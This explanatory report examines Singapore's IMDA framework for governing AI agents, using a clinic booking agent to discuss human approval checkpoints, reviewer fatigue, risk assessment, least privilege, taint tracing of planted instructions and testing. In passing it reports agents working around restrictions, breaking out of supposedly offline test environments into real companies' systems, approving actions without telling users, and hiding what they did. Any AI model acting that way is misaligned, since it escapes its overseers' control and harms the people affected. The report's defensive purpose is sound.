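| All 200 requests, and she is tired | 2 of 2 | 15% | 8.5 |
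| 20 well-chosen requests | 1.8 of 2 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 20 badly chosen requests | 1 of 2 | 90% | 5.5 |

The share of harmful actions a human reviewer stops is the share that reaches her multiplied by the share she catches. If she catches 90% of those she sees, the checkpoints must cover more than two thirds of all harmful actions to stop more of them than the original arrangement did. Cutting the number of approval requests without knowing which actions are likely to be harmful could therefore let more harmful actions through.

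Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 difficult actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The result depends on the assumed fatigue, so it shows how extra review could reduce safety but not how quickly real people tire.

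### How much do real reviewers catch?

The 60% in the example may be too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

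Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89.0% of them. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total caught to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake had few consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in this result, because it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many users. But its figures from real use also support the result. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Reviewers seem to pay more attention to substantial decisions that come up less often.

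The 80 volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did much better, rejecting 45% of harmful requests even with a conventional prompt. However, half the requests they saw were harmful. Only one in a hundred of the requests the receptionist sees is harmful, so the receptionist has much less reason to expect one.

### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often, so fewer approvals may not mean that they have become careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the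 agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent or asked for corrections after about half of their prompts, even when they relied on it to write all the code.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They restricted it in advance, agreed a plan with it, split the job into small pieces and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who relied on tests in this way would have missed the hidden defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, because code with those defects passed the supplied checks.

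Many experienced users therefore seem to supervise in another way, but some of their habits are plainly risky. In Anthropic's August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

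Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits programming because a developer can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it, but the receptionist can't unsend an email. If she supervises the agent as developers do, the clinic still needs an approval step before the agent does anything she couldn't reverse.

### Which actions deserve a checkpoint?

IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Using irreversibility as the criterion seems likely to keep the number of checkpoints low. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude classified the calls.

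The same rule would require far more approvals at the clinic. Each booking involves an email and a payment, which both count as irreversible, so the receptionist would have to give 80 approvals for 40 bookings a day. The clinic would do better to let software send a fixed confirmation to the address on file and charge the standard deposit without her approval. She would then review only emails written by the agent and non-standard charges.

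Requiring approval for unusual behaviour helps catch errors that look odd, such as IMDA's example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. It would not catch the agent's mistake of booking the mole patient for 3 April instead of 4 March, because both dates are ordinary. A checkpoint for high-stakes bookings might catch that mistake, provided something other than the agent identifies which bookings are high-stakes. If the agent decides which patients are urgent, it can misjudge a case and therefore skip the checkpoint. The doctor could mark urgent follow-ups in a separate field that the booking software reads.

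The timing of a checkpoint also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They compared a single check at the end with a few intermediate checks, placed where a mathematical model predicted the shortest total time. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people reviewed only the latest steps. Tasks took about 29% less time with intermediate checks when the agent made its mistake early, but 4.5% more when it made its mistake late.

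The experiment measured time, not how many harmful actions people missed. Still, its finding about early mistakes suggests that the clinic's first checkpoint could come before the agent opens a record. Someone could confirm the patient's identity at that point, because a wrong patient number makes every later step wrong.

### What should an approval request contain?

IMDA advises deployers to keep approval requests short and clear, avoid long logs, and state the risk. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request, each with 20 people who made 12 decisions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoices into a file, then asked to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were both allowed, so a reviewer could see the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier instruction.

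| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

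A short approval request is dangerous if it omits the steps that led the agent to make it. Reviewers who saw the full log did much better than those who saw a short description, even though IMDA tells deployers to avoid logs. The results for requests that stated the action's consequence support the other half of IMDA's advice, but less firmly. After statistical adjustment, reviewers who saw these requests did 7.9 percentage points better than those who saw the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

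IMDA also suggests including a confidence score. This could backfire if reviewers treat the score as evidence, as the doctors seem to have done with citations. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but still sounded very confident.

Version 1.5 also warns that an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) may not faithfully explain its actions. Yet one of IMDA's sample controls is to log the agent's plan and reasoning for the user to verify. The log is useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that Mrs Lee asked to move her appointment, the receptionist needs to see Mrs Lee's email. Hossain and colleagues built their statements from a separate record of the agent's tool calls, never from its own account. A clinic should ask its supplier to do the same.

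### How to audit a reviewer

IMDA recommends checking whether human review still works by tracking the override rate, or how often people reject or change an agent's proposals. A low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it can also occur because the agent's proposals are good.

An override rate, the share of requests that a reviewer rejects, doesn't show how many harmful requests were approved. Suppose two clinics each review 1,000 requests. The first clinic's agent makes 10 harmful requests, and the reviewer rejects them all. The second clinic's agent makes 50, and the reviewer rejects 10. Both clinics have an override rate of 1%, but the second clinic's reviewer approves 40 harmful requests. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous in the same way, and Anthropic could only show that people were missing dangerous commands by planting some.

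A clinic could do this too, using fake requests that do nothing when approved. Twenty of them would give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who caught 12 could have a true catch rate of about 40% to 80%. The test might also keep her alert for a while. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, although just six people were in that situation.

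Response times, IMDA's other indicator, also need careful interpretation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But a reviewer can also be quick because the request is well designed. In the table above, reviewers took less time with the statement of the consequence than with the log, and approved fewer harmful requests. The clinic should therefore compare a reviewer's times on similar requests. A reviewer who knows about the audit can also wait 20 seconds and then click without having read anything.

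IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm. If nearly all reviewers approve actions without reading them, this check would flag the careful reviewers.

### When nobody is there to approve

IMDA advises that the system refuse by default if the approver can't be reached, or if an agent tries something new for which the organisation has no approval policy. This is probably IMDA's most dependable remedy, because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. But the booking software has to enforce the refusal, because an agent may otherwise get around it, as Claude's habit of working around restrictions shows.

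Refusing to act without approval can also cause harm. If a patient with chest pain writes on a Saturday and the agent isn't allowed to move another appointment without approval, the patient gets no slot. The clinic would need a fixed reply with an emergency number and someone on call. Without these, staff may blame the safeguard and switch it off. The rule also doesn't help when a reviewer is present but inattentive.

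### Tencent's CodeBuddy

The Chinese technology company Tencent has tried to combine several of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use to plan, write, test and deploy software. According to IMDA's case study, the approval CodeBuddy needs by default depends on the action.

| Action | Default approval |
|---|---|
| Reading files or listing folders | None |
| Editing files | Required, and valid for that session |
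| Running a shell command | Required, then permanent for that project or command |
| Making a network request | Required |
| Using an outside tool through MCP | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check for each new server |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for prototypes and stricter ones for projects that involve passwords, sensitive data or live systems. This should reduce the number of pointless requests, but a long-lasting approval can also cover later actions that no one has checked. If the clinic copied the rule for editing files, the receptionist could approve one change to the calendar in the morning and so allow the agent to cancel eleven appointments in the afternoon.

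The approvals that last longest are for shell commands, which can do more damage than many edits. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands for suspicious additions. If an engineer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This protection depends on the monitor recognising the change. Letting an agent read files without approval also suits a clinic less well than a software project, because the agent can repeat the contents of a patient's file elsewhere.

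CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the command backs up a database. The explanation calls this a "read-only operation" and correctly states that the original will not change. It also identifies the new file as a full copy and gives its location, but doesn't specify who will be able to open it. The explanation would reassure a reviewer worried about deletion, but it doesn't give enough information to judge the risk of a data breach. The case study gives no figures on how many harmful commands the engineers approve.

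### Who answers for the mistake?

If the referral letter goes out with the wrong patient's results, several organisations may have contributed. IMDA's value chain includes the model developer, the platform provider, the application developer, the tool providers, the deployer and the end user. Each can reasonably believe that somebody else's check will catch a bad letter, much as the agents in a team left problems to one another.

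People who work directly with an agent may know little about it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran on. A deployer may not know whether a person approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Claude set to "Needs approval", an automated reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user, including the creation of an email draft. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

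IMDA holds the deployer accountable whatever its suppliers do. It advises organisations to settle each party's duties by contract, ask suppliers for logs and security controls, and keep sensitive data away from agents they can't observe well enough. A contract may help the clinic recover its costs, but the receptionist still won't catch the wrong results if the approval screen doesn't show them.

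IMDA recommends dividing responsibility by role within an organisation. PwC Singapore did so for an agent system that drafts internal reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and users check each draft before relying on it. A small clinic would probably have to give the first three jobs to the practice manager. She should also have the power to reduce the number of requests or switch the agent off, because the receptionist can't make up for a badly designed checkpoint by reading requests faster.

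## How can an organisation estimate and limit the risk of a particular agent?

The practice manager can prevent more harm before the agent handles its first email, when she decides what it may read, change and pay for. IMDA asks organisations to begin by assessing risk, which depends on the likelihood that something goes wrong and the impact if it does. The organisation then weighs the risk against the benefits. Some tasks don't suit an agent and may work better as a deterministic workflow, in which conventional software follows the same steps every time.

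An organisation can combine likelihood and impact by multiplying them. Suppose the agent gets 1% of bookings wrong and each mistake takes S$20 of staff time to fix. At 40 bookings a day for 250 days, the clinic makes 10,000 bookings a year, and the 100 wrong ones cost S$2,000. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that the agent leaks the whole patient list, at a cost of S$2 million. The expected loss is again S$2,000 a year. The clinic could pay for the wrong bookings indefinitely, but the leak might close it, so the manager needs to consider likelihood and impact separately as well as their product.

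### The factors, applied to the clinic

Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a version of the booking agent that can read and edit patients' records, read the billing file, write to the calendar, email patients, take and refund deposits, and browse the web. It also keeps notes between conversations. The table rates this agent on IMDA's factors, including the last two, which were added in version 1.5. The ratings are one possible judgement.

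| Factor | Affects | What raises the risk | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Mistakes are costly, or important work depends on the agent | Medium: most bookings are routine, but some are urgent |
| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent reads personal or confidential data, especially if it stores them between sessions | High: diagnoses, billing details and stored notes |
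| Access to external systems | Impact | The agent can leak data to outside systems or overload them | High: email, payments and the web |
| Scope of action | Impact | The agent can change data as well as read them, or has many tools | High: it edits records and moves money |
| Reversibility | Impact | Nobody can easily undo its actions | Mixed: staff can move a booking but can't recall an email |
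| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent chooses its own steps | Medium: it follows a procedure for ordinary bookings |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | The task has many steps or needs fine judgement | Medium: it must decide who may know what |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | The agent reads material that outsiders control | High: strangers' emails and web pages |
| Operation by an outside party | Likelihood | The deployer can't fully see or control the agent | High: the supplier runs it |
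| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents interact, or other factors combine | Medium: one agent, but many connections |

Access to external systems affects both the likelihood and the impact of harm. A web browser exposes the agent to strangers' text, which makes an attack more likely, and lets the agent send data out, which makes a successful attack worse. IMDA also points out that a change that creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale, is hard to reverse even when the software has an undo button.

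### No formula and no threshold

IMDA gives no formula for combining these factors and no score above which an organisation should reject an agent. This is partly sensible, because a hospital and a gym shouldn't tolerate the same errors. Nobody has reliable probabilities to put into a formula either, so even a precise score would be based on guesses. In the payment experiments, for example, the same false claim about stock misled one model in most trials and hardly ever misled another.

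Two careful people could assess the same agent and disagree about its risk, and a supplier can call its product "low risk" without saying how it reached that conclusion. A manager who already wants the agent can adjust her ratings until the result looks acceptable. She could guard against this by writing down her limits before she starts rating the agent. For example, one limit might be that no single email may expose more than one patient's record.

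An organisation that invents its own scoring system should avoid averaging the scores. Suppose it scores each of the ten factors from 1 to 3. An agent that scores 3 for sensitive data and 1 for everything else would average 1.2, which looks safe even if the data are HIV diagnoses. Adding up the scores also misses the extra risk when factors combine. Sensitive data and strangers' emails are much more dangerous together than either is alone, as Willison's lethal trifecta shows.

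Some organisations set a review process for each level of risk. The pharmaceutical company MSD, according to its account in version 1.5, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those at the middle levels get an AI impact assessment, and those at the highest may go on to testing and a review of the company's wider systems.

### Which harms matter most?

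The ratings show where the clinic is exposed but not what might happen to it, so the manager also needs to trace possible incidents from start to finish. IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means describing the specific steps an attacker could take to compromise the system. She should also describe, step by step, how mistakes could cause harm without an attacker.

A wrong appointment is probably the most frequent harm. A phone call usually fixes it, but a patient with a suspicious mole could be seen a month late. Confirmations sent to the wrong patient should be less common, but the clinic can't take them back. A wrong edit to a list of medicines is probably rarer still and could injure someone. A wrong refund costs S$50, or more if a fault repeats it overnight.

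In the worst case, a stranger's email makes the agent send out many patients' records. The clinic can't estimate well how likely this is, but the supplier's version has everything such an attack needs. The clinic should not deploy that version, especially since ordinary bookings need only part of its access.

### Changing one thing at a time

The manager could ask the supplier for three changes and consider each separately.

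| Change | Which risk falls | What the clinic loses | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only records | The agent can't corrupt a medical record | Staff must enter the changes that patients report | The agent can still disclose what it reads |
| No open web | Web pages can't plant instructions, and data can't leave in a web address | The agent can't look up an insurer's rules for a patient | Patients' emails can still contain instructions |
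| Approval for refunds | Fewer wrong refunds go out, if staff read the requests | Patients wait longer, and staff have more to approve | The agent still takes wrong deposits |

Making the records read-only reduces the impact of a mistake but has no effect on leaks. Data from any of the agent's five sources could still leak through any of its three outbound tools (email, payments and the browser), which gives 15 possible paths. Removing the browser reduces these to ten and closes one of the ways in for an attacker. Requiring approval for refunds does not change the number of paths.

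Removing the browser is the easiest decision, because the agent seldom needs it. IMDA's similar example of least privilege is a coding assistant that may not need broad web search if it already has up-to-date software documentation. Making the records read-only creates more work, since someone has to type in every new address. The case for having a receptionist approve refunds is weakest, because the receptionist already has too much to approve.

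None of these changes makes the agent less likely to confuse two patients with the same name. To limit the harm from such a mistake, the clinic would need to restrict what the records tool returns and leave private details out of the confirmation.

### Why a limit in the system is safer than an instruction

The clinic could protect refunds without asking the receptionist. If it tells the agent in its prompt never to refund more than the patient paid, the model could still misapply this rule, as it could the rule about asking before it cancels anything, or act on an email that claims an exception. IMDA adds that people tend to write such instructions inconsistently, while a limit in the system applies equally to every user.

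The supplier could instead build a refund tool that accepts only a booking number. The tool would look up the deposit, check that nobody had already refunded it, and return the money to the original card. The agent could not enter a larger amount or another card, whatever it had read. It could still refund the wrong booking, but the clinic could lose no more than the S$50 deposit on each one.

Software can also enforce the order of steps in a procedure. If the agent must identify a patient before it opens a record, the software can keep the record locked until that check has succeeded. IMDA considers this more robust than telling the agent to follow the steps in order.

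Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that automates compliance work, used a fixed rule to reduce its agent's factual errors. The agent answers security questionnaires from a client's past documents, and during development it sometimes relied on expired documents. The company added version numbers, expiry dates and the links between documents to its database, so that software selects only current, relevant documents. The company reports that the agent cut a job at a Hong Kong financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but gives no error rates before or after the change.

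A deployer can limit autonomy in a similar way. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to read customers' financial documents and draft memos on where their wealth came from. OCBC says the agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, each has a narrow task, and people make the decisions. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world*, a summary of an industry event, reports an IBM speaker's view that most of IBM's clients in the region were keen on agents that use tools over several steps, but were limiting the agents' autonomy.

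Fixed rules work only for risks that someone can define in advance. An access control can't enforce an instruction such as "don't tell a patient anything upsetting by email". IMDA accepts that another model may be the best safeguard for such risks, including harmful content, and advises organisations to add monitoring or human review where a limit is unreliable. Simple limits can also reduce harm while the agent is running. A maximum of 20 emails an hour would prevent the agent from emailing 5,000 people in a morning, though not from leaking the first record.

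System limits can also fail if someone sets them up wrongly. Anthropic's security tests were supposed to run without internet access, but its models broke into real companies' systems. The clinic should try the forbidden actions itself and check that the software blocks them.

### Following untrusted text with taint tracing

To decide where to put a limit, the clinic needs to know where strangers' text can go. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps every workflow and interaction to show how untrusted data can move through a system, and refers readers to draft guidance from CSA for the details. The idea is to treat data from an untrusted source as tainted, along with anything derived from them. Suppose the clinic has added a second agent that texts reminders to patients. The tracing might go like this:

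1. An email arrives from a stranger, and the manager marks it as tainted.
2. The booking agent reads the email. Nobody can reliably tell which of the agent's later words the email influenced, so she marks everything the agent writes in that session, including its tool calls.
3. The agent saves a note and adds a comment to the calendar. She marks both, because they will remain after someone deletes the email.
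4. The next morning, the reminder agent reads the calendar. It has no access to the inbox, but the stranger's words have now reached it.
5. The reminder agent can text any patient, so there is a path from a stranger to every patient's phone.

The clinic could cut this path by removing the comment box from the calendar. The booking agent could then pass on only a date, a time and a patient number, and software could check that each was valid. An attacker might still choose which valid date goes in, so the change would limit what the attacker can do without making the data trustworthy.

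Tracing can also correct the factor ratings. IMDA contrasts an internal knowledge base, which trusted staff maintain, with the open web. Patients may have written parts of records that look internal, such as the reason for a visit on a registration form. An instruction typed into that form could reach the agent months later.

The map shows that a path exists but not how likely anyone is to use it. The map may also become hard to use, because once an agent reads one tainted item, everything it writes is marked as tainted too. It tracks only untrusted data, so it would not reveal errors that involve no outsider, such as an agent mixing up two patients.

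### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a business automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent may do.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
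| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | The agent, once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the accounts structure | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live software, security or permissions | People only |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the first tier biweekly. Dayos says it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The company is describing a product it sells, and it gives no figures for the agent's mistakes.

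This is a good method for a small organisation to copy, because it is easier to answer three questions consistently than to assess ten factors. But Dayos seems too generous in calling every first-tier action reversible. If the agent resets a password for someone impersonating an employee, an engineer can reset it again, but the audit might not discover the mistake until days later, and the intruder may already have read the employee's email by then.

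The agent also reads each request and decides whether to resolve it or pass it to a person. Someone who wanted more permissions might word the request to look like a routine one about access. The third tier is therefore secure only if the agent's own credentials can't change permissions, however it classifies the request.

At the clinic, the agent could answer questions about opening hours by itself, but staff would have to approve any proposal it made to move another patient's appointment. It would have no tool for editing medical records.

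### Starting with less access

GovTech limited the possible impact of its coding agents while it learned how they behaved. In October 2025 it gave Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode only to its own employees, who could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data. It added Claude Code in April 2026. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5, extends access to developers at other government agencies and then to outside vendors and contractors. The first approved MCP server is for Figma, a design tool, and others follow according to demand and risk.

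The first phase also revealed problems with the safeguards. Developers had to approve too many commands, so GovTech let them run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval. It also simplified the complicated setup for connecting to approved MCP servers. An organisation that began with every user and tool at once would have met these problems on a larger scale. GovTech's account doesn't include the number of errors or security incidents in either phase, so readers can't tell from it how much harm the gradual rollout prevented.

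The clinic could begin by using the agent only for one doctor's routine eye tests, about five bookings a day, and checking each booking against the patient's email. It should decide in advance what would justify adding a second doctor, because the agent may have made mistakes nobody noticed even if no one has complained.

IMDA's case study on OpenClaw shows that a popular agent may need a lot of work before it is safe to use. The case study is official advice that draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA, Microsoft and Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing and delivery company, but it doesn't record the results of a deployment. OpenClaw launched with limited security controls, and its default settings are permissive. Its add-ons, called skills, come from third parties who may not be trustworthy.

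IMDA advises users to keep OpenClaw off their main work or personal device if the device holds sensitive data, and to give the agent its own identity and credentials. It also advises them to restrict the messaging channels that can reach the agent, log its actions, and avoid leaving it unsupervised for long. Before launch, it recommends testing the restrictions by attempting disallowed actions.

Most of this advice protects the person or company running the agent. It would probably have done little to protect the gym member whom Andrew's agent removed from the waiting list, because the weakness was in the gym's software.

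### What the Starter Kit tests

An assessment also depends on assumptions about how the agent behaves, which the clinic can test. IMDA released its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists its four steps, which the clinic could apply as follows:

1. Identify the risks. The manager chooses the disclosure of one patient's details to another.
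2. Design the tests. She creates two fictitious patients with the same name and has one of them write in about a rash. In other tests, the email contains a planted instruction or the calendar returns an error.
3. Analyse the results and logs. The confirmation may go to the right patient even though the agent opened both records on the way.
4. Monitor the agent and test it again. The clinic looks for the same behaviour in real bookings, and repeats the tests when the supplier changes the model.

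Chee reports that the kit also covers the decisions an agent makes along the way and whether its safeguards work as expected. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The kit extends IMDA's earlier *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which covers chatbots and similar applications. Those voluntary guidelines drew on tests by more than 30 companies.

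Version 1.5 of the framework adds advice on testing. Testers should run the same case many times, because an agent may handle it differently each time, and should also try small changes to the case's wording. The test environment should resemble the real one closely, but an untested agent shouldn't be able to affect real patients.

### What a passed test does not establish

An agent that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 runs and a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure make a rate above 1% unlikely, but can't rule out a rate just below it. At 40 bookings a day, a 1% rate would mean two failures in a five-day week, on average. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the clinic would need about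 30,000 runs without a failure.

This calculation also assumes that the test emails resemble real ones. An attacker will look for wording that the testers didn't try, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. There is also no agreed standard for a good enough result. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, the minister said that Singapore would eventually need standards for agents, and that it was "still very early days".

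A clinic without its own testers could hire an outside firm. The Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes an accreditation programme for companies that look for weaknesses in AI products before launch. AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, runs the programme and accredited its first five firms in October 2026. Accreditation lasts a year and applies to the testing firm, not the agents it tests.

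Ng, IMDA's chief executive, said accredited firms are recognised for particular skills and can't necessarily test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which predates the launch, gives the January kit for chatbots as an example of the guidelines it would use to judge a firm's testing. The clinic should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents.

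The foundation also warns that an assessment covers only a defined set of risks at the time of the test. It does not cover later updates, differences between the tested version and the one in use, or problems caused by connecting the product to other companies' systems. These exclusions matter for the clinic's agent because it depends on an outside payment company and on a model that its supplier can change.

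### Who accepts the risk that remains?

Residual risk is the risk left after an organisation has applied its safeguards. IMDA writes that some risk will always remain, and that the organisation must decide whether that risk is tolerable. AI Verify Foundation states that an organisation that hires an accredited testing firm is still responsible for accepting the risk and for any further safeguards.

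Suppose the clinic removes the browser, restricts the agent to appointment details, and installs the refund tool that accepts only a booking number. The manager could then tell the clinic's owner which risks remain: about once a month, a confirmation may reach the wrong patient and reveal the date and time of an appointment, and a stranger might still fill part of the calendar with false bookings. The owner needs a description this specific to decide whether to accept the risk, because "low residual risk" doesn't describe what might happen to anyone.

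Somebody with the power to stop the project should decide whether to accept the risk. IMDA makes leaders, such as directors and department heads, responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on data. If nobody at the clinic formally decides, the receptionist in effect accepts the risk with each approval.

Acceptance should also end when the agent changes. IMDA recommends that organisations define what triggers a new review, such as a model update, a new tool, unusual behaviour or a change in the law. It suggests a full review for a model update or greater autonomy, and a lighter one for minor prompt changes. That distinction may be too simple, because in the pricing experiments a sentence in the prompt about long-run profit raised prices substantially.

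The owner should also compare the agent's remaining risk with that of the alternatives. An online form that shows free slots and takes a S$50 deposit could handle many routine bookings without a language model. The clinic could then keep the agent for messages that don't fit the form, though it is most likely to misunderstand those messages.

Patients would suffer most from a wrong appointment or a leaked diagnosis, but they have no part in the decision. IMDA advises organisations to tell people at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data, and which person to contact if something goes wrong. A patient who doesn't accept the risk can then phone the clinic instead, if it still has staff to take calls.

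## What does the framework leave out, and is voluntary guidance enough?

The clinic's owner can accept a risk only if somebody has described it to her. A manager who works from IMDA's five outcomes will tell her about wrong bookings, overstepped permissions, unfair treatment, leaks and disrupted systems. Other organisations' lists include some risks that have no equivalent in IMDA's.

### Four lists side by side

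*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) described GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework a month before IMDA launched its own framework. IMDA drew on ARC to describe the parts of an agent.

Khoo and colleagues describe each risk by which element of the system it comes from, how the system fails, and what harm follows. An element may be a component such as memory, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability such as making payments. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. In one of their examples, a badly built tool doesn't check who the user is before it carries out a privileged action. Their 20 elements, three kinds of failure and nine kinds of harm give 540 combinations. Many make no sense, and the researchers suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. GovTech's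 *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls to reduce them.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software weaknesses, released a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real case for most of its ten entries. For example, it cites EchoLeak in the entry on attackers who hijack an agent's goal. Most of the list concerns attacks, but it also includes cascading failures, polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions, and "rogue agents".

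The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers all general-purpose AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (AI failing or operating outside its intended limits), and systemic risks (broader harms to society). DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* explains that malfunctions are more serious with agents because people have less control over what agents do.

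| Risk | IMDA | GovTech's ARC Framework | OWASP Top 10 | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | Yes | Yes | Mainly as cascading failures | Yes, under reliability |
| Unauthorised actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, under loss of control |
| Biased or unfair actions | Yes | Yes | No | No section of its own |
| Data breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a result of attacks | No section of its own |
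| Disruption to connected systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, under cyberattacks |
| Deliberate misuse by whoever runs the agent | No | Crime is a listed harm, but no kind of failure fits it | No | Yes |
| An agent that works against its instructions or hides what it did | Only through its effects | Misalignment is one form of agent failure | Yes, as rogue agents | Yes, under loss of control |
| Effects on jobs and human autonomy | Only the loss of employees' skills | No | No | Yes |

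A list may leave out a risk for good reason. OWASP deals with security, so bias is outside its subject, and a clinic can do little about national employment. The agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because IMDA borrows from GovTech and refers readers to OWASP for security threats. IMDA's list has the advantage of being short, since a practice manager can remember five outcomes but will probably never work through 88 controls.

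### When the agent does what its owner wants

Suppose a dishonest clinic owner tells an AI agent to charge patients for blood tests they never had. If the agent charges them as instructed, it makes no error by the owner's standards, and it stays within its permitted scope because the owner sets that scope. The patients still lose money, but none of the five outcomes IMDA lists clearly describes this harm. Nor would any of them clearly describe the harm if a scammer used an agent to write to thousands of pensioners.

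Khoo and colleagues include fraud, scams and smuggling in their list of harms. But they ask for every risk to be linked to a type of failure, and a fraudster's agent that works as intended hasn't failed. An organisation that followed their method strictly might therefore also leave out fraud, although they describe their categories as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid system.

IMDA's omission is understandable, because fraudsters won't follow voluntary advice. The government relies on other measures against criminals. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) told the MP Alex Yeo that the Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police prevent and disrupt scams that use AI. Teo said in October that AI companies' own safeguards are insufficient, because malicious users can download open models and run them independently. In *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, Chee (2026)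 says Singapore has "no better alternative" than stronger cyberdefences.

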